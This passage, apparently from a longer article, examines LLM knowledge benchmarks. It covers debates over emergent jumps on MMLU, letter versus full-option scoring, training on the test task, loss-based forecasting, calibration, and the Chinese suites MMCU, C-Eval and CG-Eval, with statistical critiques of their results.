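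They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. Performance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition jumped as models grew when they scored exact answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models got a few exact answers right, which earlier tests had been too small to detect. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures: exact match, and whether the correct option was the most probable.

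This is strong evidence for arithmetic, but it applies less well to MMLU. The answer to an MMLU question is one letter, so errors don't multiply across tokens. Each question still has a threshold. If the correct letter's probability rises from 20% to 24% to 28% while the strongest wrong letter stays at 26%, the model earns the point only at 28%. But different questions should cross that threshold at different model sizes, so averaging over 14,000 questions should smooth the steps. The average jumps only if many questions cross at about the same model size.

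Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reproduced the shape of MMLU's curve with models that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a model got every character in a group right. This shows that scoring can produce such a curve, but not that it produced the one on MMLU, which they did not test and where each question counts separately. They also say that some emergent abilities may be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, objects that performance on several BIG-Bench tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet, still jumps when the measure changes.

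Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) directly tested how accuracy changes as loss falls in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text and tested copies saved about every 43 billion training tokens. On both MMLU and the Chinese suite C-Eval, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which accuracy rose. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the actual next tokens is about 11%. The 2.2 threshold depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other model families.

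At the same loss, a small model trained on more text scored about the same as a larger one trained on less, so model size made no separate difference. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed near chance on MMLU.

They then replaced accuracy with two measures that change gradually: the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Both measures improved once the loss fell below the same threshold. The Brier score had also been falling before that, but a model can lower it without learning any answers, by spreading its probability evenly over the four options (a score of 0.75) instead of putting it all on a wrong one (a score of 2). The use of accuracy rather than a gradual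 measure therefore does not explain the jump on MMLU.

### Picking the letter and knowing the answer

The answer format is a better explanation. To choose a letter, a model has to compare the four options and link the best one to its label. When a tester instead scores each option's full text, the model only has to give the right text a higher probability than the wrong ones. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) argue in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing models, that small base models need this second method because choosing among labelled options is very different from the text prediction they were trained for.

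Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters on MMLU. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values, each on 210 billion tokens. The models averaged 25.9% when scored by letters and 37.5% when scored by full options. During training, the full-option score rose almost continuously, while the letter score fluctuated around chance.

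Large models, by contrast, score higher by letters. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% by letters and 60.6% by full options, perhaps because it can compare the options when it sees them side by side. To find where the change happens, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its letter score jumped and overtook its full-option score. The probability of the correct letter also jumped, which agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that the jump remains under a gradual measure.

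The 12 points above chance may overstate what the small models knew, because the right option is sometimes just the more natural phrase, which full-option scoring favors. This scoring also fails on questions with the option "none of the above", since the probability of those words has little to do with whether they are true. Still, the two scores had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models, so they seem to measure much of the same thing.

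*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar order when it tested the same facts in different formats during training. Completing a sentence with the right fact became possible after 70,000 training steps, answering an open question after 85,000, and picking the answer from several options after 99,000. A negated version of the multiple-choice task took 868,000 steps.

Du and colleagues saw accuracy on RACE, a reading test from English exams, rise from the start of training, even though its multiple-choice format is similar to MMLU's. If choosing a letter were the only obstacle, accuracy on RACE should have been flat at first too. They think MMLU accuracy stays flat for longer because its questions are harder, and difficulty probably does play some part.

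Most recent base models are past this stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the open model OLMo 2, scores MMLU only by answer letters because all the models it compares do much better that way.

### Practice on multiple-choice questions

If the format is the obstacle, training on it should remove the obstacle. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained after it. From around that time, developers increasingly reported adding instructions and question-and-answer text to their training data, or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers call this "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because the model trains on the same kind of question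 as the benchmark's but need not have seen the benchmark's own questions.

They fitted this formula to the MMLU scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the chance score, C is training compute and c is the point on the compute scale where accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model at equal compute, which was 7.3 percentage points.

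Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 or so questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. The advantage shrank to 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained the most, and some rose from chance to well above it. The extra data came to only about 30 million tokens, compared with hundreds of billions or trillions in pretraining. That seems too little to teach the older models 57 subjects, so they had probably learned much of the material already.

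Two further experiments support this reading. When only the older models were fine-tuned, they scored 8.6 points higher than their original versions, close to the advantage newer models had held. On ARC (a science test) and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored full options (0.1 and 1.2 points), but a large one when they rewrote the same questions with lettered options (12.0 and 11.4 points). On MMLU, switching from lettered to full options reduced the newer models' advantage to 0.8 points.

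Practice also lowered the compute at which older models' accuracy on MMLU began to rise, from about 1.3 × 10²² operations without fine-tuning to 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000 practice questions and 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000. The first figure corresponds to a model with about 7 billion parameters and the last to one with about 410 million. Because the formula assumes a flat stretch followed by a rise, it gives a starting point even for fairly smooth data, so the researchers also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The line explained 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% after 64,000 questions, by which point most of the jump in accuracy had become a steady rise.

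This also helps explain the 2020 results. UnifiedQA had been trained on earlier question sets, and it improved steadily with size. GPT-3 had no such training, and its letter score jumped between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Choosing correctly from a list is a useful ability, but the jump is poor evidence that knowledge of law or medicine appears suddenly in that range.

### Predicting accuracy from training loss

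Developers want to know what an expensive model will score before they train it. They can forecast its loss well from small training runs, and the results of Du and colleagues suggest that benchmark accuracy partly follows from loss, so developers may be able to forecast some of that too. But if a small model scores at chance, its accuracy can't be used to predict how high a large model will score or when accuracy will start to rise.

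Even above chance, accuracy is harder to predict than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the problem to the probabilities that models assign to incorrect answers. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer's text from 2% to 4%. If the most likely wrong answer rises from 1% to 3%, the model is still right, but if it rises to 5%, the model is now wrong. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

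They followed individual questions across five model families and twelve benchmarks, treating each MMLU subject as a separate test. On the difficult part of ARC, their example, the probability of the right answer rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) on about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the listed options, only 40% of questions showed such a correlation. Accuracy correlated with compute even less. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, although Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used that score a year earlier to eliminate sudden jumps in measured performance.

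Newer methods try to get around this. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips loss and predicts accuracy directly from compute. It finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that a similar direct law works only once a task is above chance, which rules out small models on MMLU's letter format. The paper instead looks for measurements that change early in training. It uses the first 80,000 steps of a run to forecast accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute, and includes MMLU in its tests.

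Another approach also predicts benchmark scores from loss, but uses more than a single average. An average doesn't show which tokens a model predicts well, so two models with the same average loss can score differently on a benchmark. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) combines losses on many kinds of text, because a test like MMLU draws on both knowledge and reasoning. Fitting its formula accurately takes more than 200 separate sets of text.

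*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) raises small models' scores above the flat stretch by giving them hints, such as a worked solution, that make the questions easier. It then uses the way accuracy changes with hints and model size to forecast a large model's accuracy without hints. Across all the benchmarks and model families in the study, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard forecast. That is accurate enough to predict a rise from 25% to 44%, but not to rank two similar models.

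### Strong and weak subjects

GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, with subject scores ranging from 69% on US Foreign Policy to 26% on College Chemistry. For a subject with only 100 questions, the 95% interval is about 60% to 78% for the higher score and about 17% to 35% for the lower one. The difference between these two subjects is therefore real, but the exact ranking of subjects in the middle is not reliable. UnifiedQA's scores were also uneven, with a high of 82.5% on Marketing. Neither model reached the estimated expert level in any subject.

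Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects involve mathematics or calculation. The model also scored near chance on Professional Law and on Moral Scenarios, which asks whether people's actions in short stories are wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues found these two results especially worrying because they want future models to recognise what is legal and ethical. The unusual format of the Moral Scenarios questions may account for part of their difficulty, which makes that score harder to interpret.

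"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also tested whether more data would fix the weakness in law. Fine-tuned on about 2,000 extra law questions, RoBERTa-base scored 32.8% on Professional Law. With additional pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of court cases before the fine-tuning, it scored 36.1%. The paper suggests that specialised text helps but may not be enough. However, RoBERTa-base has only 125 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the same text would have on a model of GPT-3's size.

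### Knowing a rule and applying it

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 does better on foreign policy than on arithmetic because it picks up declarative knowledge (facts and rules) more readily than procedural knowledge (how to carry something out). For example, when they asked it about the order of operations in arithmetic, which American pupils learn as PEMDAS, it correctly listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition and subtraction. But it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3, the result of ignoring the parentheses, instead of 4.

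A single sum is little evidence of a weakness in calculation, but GPT-3 also scored low on calculation subjects. The test format may have made the weakness look worse, because GPT-3 had to give a letter at once, without writing out intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues report that writing out the steps improved performance on mathematical word problems only for models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. The largest GPT-3 was above that level, so it might have scored higher on MMLU's mathematics if it had been allowed to show its working.

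Hendrycks and colleagues also say that GPT-3 learns subjects in an unusual order, because it scored 35.0% on College Mathematics and 47.4% on College Medicine but only 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics. The gap between the two mathematics scores could be due to chance. College Mathematics has about 100 questions, so its score has a standard error of 4.8 points, almost as large as the 5.1-point gap. Adding the uncertainty in the elementary score brings the standard error of the difference to between 4.8 and 6.6 points, depending on how many questions Elementary Mathematics has. The gap would have to be at least 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

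The 17.5-point gap between College Medicine and Elementary Mathematics is too large to dismiss in this way. But medicine relies mostly on recall and mathematics on calculation, so the gap supports the distinction between facts and procedures. It gives little evidence about whether GPT-3 does better on advanced material than on basic material. Scores from one finished model also cannot show the order in which it learned things, which would require testing copies saved during training.

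### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Users can then tell which answers to check. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each of the 57 subjects. Without solved examples, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With five examples, the largest difference fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81.

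The 24-point difference is too large to be due to chance, but this is less certain for the 14-point difference. In a subject with 100 questions, chance can easily move accuracy by 10 points, and the worst of 57 subjects is likely to be one where chance increased the mismatch. The examples still seem to have helped, since the correlation, which uses all the subjects, also improved.

Averages can also hide errors, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. The researchers therefore calculated a second measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. It was 19.4% for Elementary Mathematics when the model was given no examples.

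Some of GPT-3's most confident mistakes were ones a person might make. When asked how many chromosomes all human somatic (body) cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The answer is 46, in 23 pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were likewise correct answers to a slightly different question.

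## MMCU: Chinese exams in four fields (2023)

MMCU applies MMLU's design to Chinese exam questions in medicine, law, psychology and the subjects of the national college entrance exam. Its author, Hui Zeng, tested seven models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 41.3%, and the others averaged between 20.4% and 30.0%. The results are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models also differ in many other ways. The law scores, at most 23.9%, may still be better than random guessing, because many law questions probably have several correct answers, which makes them much harder to guess.

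### Four fields and 11,846 questions

Zeng, of the Beijing company Besteasy Language Technology, released MMCU on 25 April 2023. *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* (Zeng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven more Chinese suites, including C-Eval and CMMLU, followed within eight weeks. By their count, MMCU has 3,331 questions from the college entrance exam, 2,819 on medicine, 3,695 on law and 2,001 on psychology. Zeng chose the eight entrance-exam subjects to measure a model's basic understanding of the world. The other three fields test professional knowledge, and medicine is divided into 15 subjects.

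Zeng published the answers along with the questions, so any developer can score a model without submitting its responses to a website. But the published answers can also end up in training data.

### Seven models, four of them related

All seven models were instruction-tuned. Solved examples can lower the scores of such models, so the table gives zero-shot averages.

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy (%) |
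|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 560 million | 22.7 |
| BLOOMZ | 1.1 billion | 20.4 |
| BLOOMZ | 3 billion | 29.7 |
| BLOOMZ | 7.1 billion | 30.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 6 billion | 28.2 |
| MOSS-16B | 16 billion | 20.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | 41.3 |

Zeng's text doesn't always match these figures. The abstract gives the gap between the best and worst models as nearly 18.6 points, but 41.3 minus 20.4 is 20.9. The gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and the smallest BLOOMZ model is 18.6, so Zeng probably assumed that the smallest model was also the worst. The text also ranks ChatGLM-6B second, but two BLOOMZ models have higher averages, so it comes fourth.

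The BLOOMZ models, which are tuned versions of the multilingual BLOOM models, offer the best evidence about the effect of model size. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) reports that BLOOM models of different sizes used the same tokenizer and trained on about the same amount of text, 341 billion tokens. Chinese made up 16.2% of the training text and 4.83% of the tuning data, according to *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts* (2023).

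Even within this family, accuracy did not rise steadily. It fell by 2.3 points between the two smallest models, rose by 9.3 points at 3 billion parameters and then hardly changed. With nearly 12,000 questions, the standard error of an average is around 0.4 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the fall. A preference for certain answer letters might explain it, as it probably did for the small GPT-3 models on MMLU's social-science questions. The rise to 29.7% is larger, but a single step between two models is not enough to establish a threshold in model size.

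The last step, from 3 billion to 7.1 billion parameters, changes the tuning data as well as the model's size. For the largest model, Zeng used a version called BLOOMZ-7.1B-MT. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) lists it as tuned on a dataset called xP3mt, and the three smaller models as tuned on xP3. The 0.3-point gain therefore can't be attributed to size alone, and it is also small enough to be due to chance.

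Comparisons between families are harder still. MOSS-16B, from Fudan University in Shanghai, has more than five times as many parameters as the 3-billion-parameter BLOOMZ but scored 8.9 points lower. The two models also had different developers, training text and tuning, any of which could outweigh an advantage in size, so the result doesn't show that extra parameters do harm. Zeng would have needed models that differed only in size to isolate its effect.

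### The unknown size of GPT-3.5-turbo

Zeng assumed that GPT-3.5-turbo had at least 175 billion parameters, the size OpenAI had published for the largest GPT-3. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-3.5-turbo, so its results are only tentative evidence that larger models know more.

A later study found indirect evidence that the model may have been much smaller. A language model's last layer converts a list of numbers, called an embedding, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, however many tokens the vocabulary contains. Someone who collects enough outputs can therefore estimate the embedding's length without access to the model's parameters.

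*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) applied this method to nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5-turbo and found a probable embedding length of 4,096. Most known models with embeddings of that length have around 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-turbo could have many more in total if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI may also have changed the model between Zeng's test in April 2023 and this one, so the estimate may not apply to the model Zeng tested.

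GPT-3.5-turbo scored 11.3 points higher than the largest BLOOMZ model. If it had about 7 billion parameters at the time, the two models were roughly the same size, and size would explain none of that lead. If it had 175 billion, size might explain some of the lead, but the models' training also differed. Because its parameter count is uncertain, GPT-3.5-turbo, the top scorer, can't be placed reliably on a chart of MMCU scores against parameters.

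### Guessing when several answers are correct

The 25% chance score applies only to questions with one correct answer. When a question has several, a guesser has to pick all of them and no others. Four options form six pairs, four sets of three and one set of all four, so a random choice among these 11 sets is right 9.1% of the time.

This calculation assumes that an incomplete answer earns nothing and that the guesser knows more than one option is correct. A guesser who doesn't know this might also choose a single letter, which adds four possible answers and lowers the chance to 1 in 15, or 6.7%. A model that always gives a single letter gets every question of this kind wrong. Scores also depend on the marking rule. *CMMU* (2024), a later Chinese suite with questions based on images, gives no credit for an answer that includes any incorrect option.

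The chance score for MMCU's law questions depends on how many have several correct answers. Zeng and colleagues give only the total number of law questions, but *JEC-QA* (2019), a larger collection from the same qualifying exam for lawyers and judges, provides a good estimate. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues gathered its questions from the exams of 2009 to 2017 and from practice websites. After removing duplicates, they had 26,365 questions, of which 13,341 have one correct answer and 13,024 (49.4%) have several.

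In one of these questions, Alice owes Bob 3,000 yuan and offers him 10,000 yuan in counterfeit money instead, which he accepts. The model must identify which crimes Alice committed. The correct answer is selling counterfeit money, and the other options include using counterfeit money and embezzlement. A model that selected both selling and using counterfeit money would give the wrong set of answers.

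If MMCU's law questions have the same mix as JEC-QA, three ways of guessing would give these average scores:

| Way of guessing | One correct answer | Several correct answers | All law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give one letter | 25% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Know which kind of question it is, then guess | 25% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Pick any set of one to four letters | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

By this estimate, the best law score, 23.9%, is about 7 points above the strongest of the three guessing strategies, although Zeng called the law scores close to random. With 3,695 questions, the score's standard error is 0.7 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck.

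This conclusion holds even if the mix is quite different. With a share s of questions that have several correct answers, the chance score is

25% × (1 − s) + 9.1% × s

The 95% interval around the best law score runs from about 22.5% to 25.3%. The chance score is below that range if more than about 16% of the questions have several correct answers. If nearly all the questions have only one correct answer, Zeng's description is right.

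A model could still beat these chance scores without using any legal knowledge, because some sets of options may be correct more often than others. If all four options were often correct, for example, a model that selected all of them on every question with several answers would do much better than 1 in 11 on those questions. A model could reach 23.9% this way with the JEC-QA mix, but only if it identified the questions with several answers and happened to select a set that was correct on about 23% of them.

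The best law score was above chance but still poor. With a chance score of 17.1%, it rescales to only about 8 out of 100. The highest score in any of the four fields was 51.2%, which rescales to at least 35, because no mix of these questions has a chance score above 25%. Even if all the law questions had several correct answers, the best law score would rescale to about 16, still far behind. Zeng was therefore right that law was the models' weakest field, although the raw scores understate how much they knew.

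Earlier systems had also scored low on Chinese law questions. In 2019, Zhong and colleagues' best systems, which trained on such questions and looked up relevant passages in a legal database, scored only about 28% on JEC-QA. Skilled people scored 81% and unskilled people 64%.

Questions with several correct answers also lower the chance score for the overall average. Three models averaged between 20.4% and 22.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test with one correct answer per question. If only the law questions have several answers, and each field counts equally, a model that guesses one letter per question would average about 21.9%. The three models' averages may therefore reflect single-letter guesses and very little knowledge. If other fields also contain such questions, the chance score is lower still, and the same averages could reflect some knowledge.

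### A subject with about 20 questions

All seven models' scores in medical imaging, one of the 15 medical subjects, are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the subject has 20 questions, each worth 5 percentage points. With 40 questions, each would be worth 2.5 points, and the chance of all seven scores being multiples of 5% would be only about 1 in 128.

With 20 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.25 / 20) = 0.112, or about 11 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 28% to 72%. Two models scoring near 50% would have to differ by about 31 points, or more than six questions, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

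Guessing can also produce high scores on such a short test. A model guessing blindly on 20 questions with one correct answer each gets about five right, but has a 10% chance of getting eight or more. If all seven models guessed independently, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one scored 40% or higher. A reader might mistake that score for some knowledge of medical imaging.

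MMLU reduces this problem by including at least 100 test questions per subject, which Hendrycks and colleagues note is more than most exams for people contain. Human scores can be imprecise for the same reason. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark based on law exams, a law student and a doctoral-level jurist answered 30 multiple-choice questions on Swiss law. The jurist appeared to outperform the reasoning models, but the standard error can reach 9 points with so few questions, and the paper treats the result as preliminary.

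A small subject can also distort the score of its whole field. If the medicine score is the average of its subject scores, each imaging question counts around ten times as much as a typical question from the other 14 subjects, which average about 200 questions each. Four lucky guesses on imaging would then raise a model's medicine score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.14 points if all the medicine questions were pooled.

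The highest score in any subject was GPT-3.5-turbo's 69.3% on clinical medicine. If that subject has around 200 questions, the 95% interval is about 63% to 76%. The true figure is more likely to be below 69.3% than above it, because the highest of more than 150 subject scores is usually partly due to luck. The score is still clear evidence of medical knowledge, because guessing would be expected to get 25% or less, and luck could not plausibly explain the difference.

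### From choosing answers to writing them

Later in 2023, Zeng and colleagues argued that multiple-choice tests like MMCU are significantly limited because they measure comprehension but not the ability to write an answer. Their alternative, CG-Eval, has 11,000 questions that ask for definitions, short answers and calculations. The prompt for a written answer includes the approximate length of the reference answer, so that models don't gain or lose points by writing much more or less.

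Removing the options makes guessing much harder, but it creates a new problem of marking. For definitions and short answers, CG-Eval compares the model's text with a reference answer using four measures:

score = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.25 × ROUGE + 0.25 × CHRF + 0.3 × semantic similarity

BLEU and ROUGE measure the word sequences an answer shares with the reference, and CHRF does the same with characters. For semantic similarity, another model turns each text into a list of numbers, and software compares the lists. A correct answer in unusual words can therefore lose points, and a false one can gain them by repeating most of the reference. In most calculation questions, a correct final result earns full marks, and a wrong one can still earn up to 30% if the written steps resemble the reference solution.

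GPT-4 came first among 19 models, with an average of 37.89, and the last model scored 25.48. These scores are not the share of questions a model answered correctly, and can't be converted into it. They follow the same pattern with model size as the MMCU results. Within one family, Qwen-14B-Chat scored 34.72 and Qwen-7B-Chat 30.51, but mengzi-gpt-40b, from another developer, scored only 27.19 despite having 40 billion parameters.

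## C-Eval: Chinese exams at four levels (2023)

C-Eval appeared about three weeks after MMCU and is closer to MMLU in breadth, with 13,948 exam questions in 52 subjects. GPT-4 was the only one of eleven models to score above 60%. The ranking of the other models depended partly on the prompt. ChatGLM-6B beat LLaMA-65B, a model more than ten times its size, when the prompt included no solved examples, but lost to it when the prompt included five. The same reversal occurs on CMMLU, so it is probably not specific to C-Eval.

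### From middle school to professional licences

*C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) takes its questions from four levels of Chinese exams. It has 1,409 questions in 7 middle school subjects, 1,594 in 8 high school subjects, 6,249 in 25 college subjects, and 4,696 in 12 professional qualification subjects. The school subjects are the standard ones, except English and middle-school Chinese, whose exam consists mostly of written answers. The college subjects cover all 13 official categories of undergraduate degree. The professional exams include those for physicians, civil servants, tax accountants and tour guides.

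Most questions come from mock exams on the internet. Some college questions come from past exams at leading universities, which students had shared. About 2,000 other college questions are practice questions for the graduate entrance exam, which a website gave the team permission to use.

Every question has four options, one of them correct. The team discarded questions with fewer options and removed wrong options at random from those with more. Random guessing would therefore score 25% on average in every subject, unlike in MMCU. The correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the four letters, and a model that always chose C, the most common, would score 26.4%.

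Five questions per subject serve as solved examples. About a tenth of the remaining questions form a validation set with public answers, and the other 12,342 form the test set. The headline score averages the subject scores, so a question in middle-school geography (125 questions) counts more than four times as much as one in college economics (557 questions).

### A chemistry question

In one high-school question, a strong acid with pH 2 and a strong alkali with pH 13 are mixed at 25 °C to give a solution with pH 11. The model must choose the volume ratio of acid to alkali from 11:1, 9:1, 1:11 and 1:9.

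A pH of 2 means that the acid contains 0.01 moles of hydrogen ions per litre. At this temperature, a pH of 13 means 0.1 moles of hydroxide ions per litre, and a pH of 11 means 0.001. Each hydrogen ion neutralises one hydroxide ion. If x is the volume of acid and y the volume of alkali, the hydroxide left over gives

(0.1y − 0.01x) / (x + y) = 0.001

This simplifies to 0.099y = 0.011x, so x:y is 9:1, the second option. The last option, 1:9, reverses the ratio. To answer correctly, a model has to apply the chemistry, set up and solve an equation, and give the ratio in the order the question names the liquids. In the main tests, it had to do this without writing out any working.

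### The case against translating English tests

OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in other languages on a machine-translated MMLU, which is far cheaper than collecting new questions. Huang and colleagues argue that even a flawless translation would measure the wrong thing, because people in China will ask a model about Chinese history, culture and law, while English tests are biased towards knowledge of the countries that produced them. Li and colleagues make the same objection in the CMMLU paper and call MMLU's bias towards the United States especially strong.

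The objection is most convincing for subjects like law. MMLU's question about the injured salesman would still require knowledge of American law in a Chinese translation. The objection is weaker for subjects like the chemistry above, where the answer is the same everywhere. For those subjects, a translated test even has an advantage over C-Eval, because a model can be asked the same questions in two languages, which separates the model's knowledge of the subject from its command of the language. Twenty of C-Eval's 52 subjects are in STEM, so the argument from culture applies to only part of the suite.

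C-Eval's results support the argument where it applies. The Chinese model GLM-130B scored lower than ChatGPT overall but beat it by 13.7 points on modern Chinese history, 11.0 on Mao Zedong Thought and 9.8 on the tour guides' exam. MMLU has no equivalent of these subjects, so a translated MMLU would not have shown GLM-130B's clearest strengths. A fuller test would run the same models on a translated MMLU and on C-Eval and compare the rankings.

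### Keeping the questions out of training data

Questions from national exams circulate widely online, often with their answers. Huang and colleagues therefore used mock exams and small local exams, whereas MMCU had used questions from the national exams. The team also preferred PDF and Word files to web pages, assuming that developers are less likely to have extracted clean text from them. Many of these files needed manual work, such as retyping formulas. The team kept the test answers private.

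These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Because the answer key is private, C-Eval's own copy of the answers stays out of training data, but the original exam papers remain online, and many presumably include answers. Li and colleagues found 74 questions that appear word for word in both C-Eval and CMMLU. These are only about half a per cent of C-Eval, but they show that some questions circulate widely enough for two teams to find them independently. CMMLU's answers are public, including those to the 74 shared questions. The questions from the graduate-exam website are probably the best protected, because the public can't read them freely, but they make up only about a seventh of the suite.

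### The scores of eleven models

An early version of the paper, dated 17 May 2023, led with five-shot results, in which GPT-4 scored 68.7%. The final version of *C-EVAL* adds zero-shot results and uses GPT-4's 66.4% as the headline figure. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Hard" covers eight subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Hard, zero-shot |
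|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 66.4 | 68.7 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | undisclosed | 51.0 | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| Claude-v1.3 | undisclosed | 50.5 | 54.2 | 37.6 |
| Bloomz-mt | 176 billion | 44.3 | 39.0 | 30.8 |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 44.0 | 40.3 | 30.7 |
| Claude-instant-v1.0 | undisclosed | 40.6 | 45.9 | 32.1 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 6 billion | 38.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 34.7 | 38.8 | 29.8 |
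| MOSS | 16 billion | 33.1 | 31.1 | 28.4 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-13B | 13 billion | 30.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 29.6 | 33.3 | 27.5 |

These scores are out of date, as the best models have since passed 90%. At the time, 60% was a natural threshold because, according to Li and colleagues, it is the pass mark for Chinese exams.

GPT-4, ChatGPT and GLM-130B all scored lowest on the high-school exams, so difficulty for models did not rise steadily with exam level. GPT-4's published zero-shot scores average 80.7% for middle school, 60.5% for high school, 66.3% for college and 62.2% for the professional exams. Three of the eight high-school subjects belong to the Hard group, and a fourth, Chinese, was GPT-4's weakest subject overall, at 38.8%.

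Chinese was also GPT-3.5-turbo's weakest entrance-exam subject on MMCU. Zeng (2023), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding*, suspected that the model had been trained on too little Chinese text. That can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-130B, which was trained on both Chinese and English, scored only 25.8% on C-Eval's high-school Chinese, about the same as guessing.

### Where a seven-point gap comes from

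ChatGPT beat GLM-130B by 7.0 points zero-shot. The gap was 1.1 points in the humanities, 2.2 in social science, 12.3 in STEM and 7.4 in the remaining subjects, which include medicine and accounting. STEM makes up 20 of the 52 subjects and accounts for about 4.7 of the 7.0 points. If the four groups were weighted equally, the gap would be 5.8 points, so the overall lead depends partly on how many STEM subjects the benchmark includes.

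Huang and colleagues conclude that more Chinese training data may let a model match or beat ChatGPT in areas such as history, politics and law. The subject scores support this for only some of those areas. GLM-130B was well ahead on modern Chinese history and Mao Zedong Thought but tied with ChatGPT on the two school history exams. ChatGPT led in both law subjects, by 4.5 and 4.7 points, and in both school politics subjects. The two models nearly tied in the humanities overall because larger differences in individual subjects, including an 11.8-point lead for ChatGPT in high-school Chinese, mostly cancelled out.

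The team attributes the STEM gap to advanced reasoning. But the gap was only 6.0 points in the eight Hard subjects, which the team chose because they require such reasoning, compared with 16.5 in the other twelve STEM subjects. The gap was widest in college programming, computer networks, computer architecture and operating systems, where ChatGPT led by 23 to 28 points. These four account for two fifths of the STEM gap. Much of their content is factual, so GLM-130B may have been trained on less text about computers. The Hard results don't show which explanation is right, because GLM-130B scored close to chance on them and could not have scored much lower.

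### The Hard subjects

The Hard group consists of advanced mathematics, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, college physics and chemistry, and high-school mathematics, physics and chemistry. GPT-4 scored 53.3% on this group and GLM-130B scored 30.7%. On a scale where random guessing (25%) is 0 and a perfect score is 100, these results become 38 and 8.

Most of the other models also scored close to chance, though usually above it. The group has about 1,400 test questions, so the standard error is about 1.2 points and a score of around 30% is very unlikely to be pure guessing. Only Chinese-Alpaca-13B, at 24.4%, was clearly no better than guessing. Still, the seven models with disclosed sizes from Bloomz-mt to Chinese-LLaMA-13B span only about six points on the Hard questions, compared with 15 points on the whole suite, so the Hard scores are of little use for ranking them.

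### Six billion parameters against 65 billion

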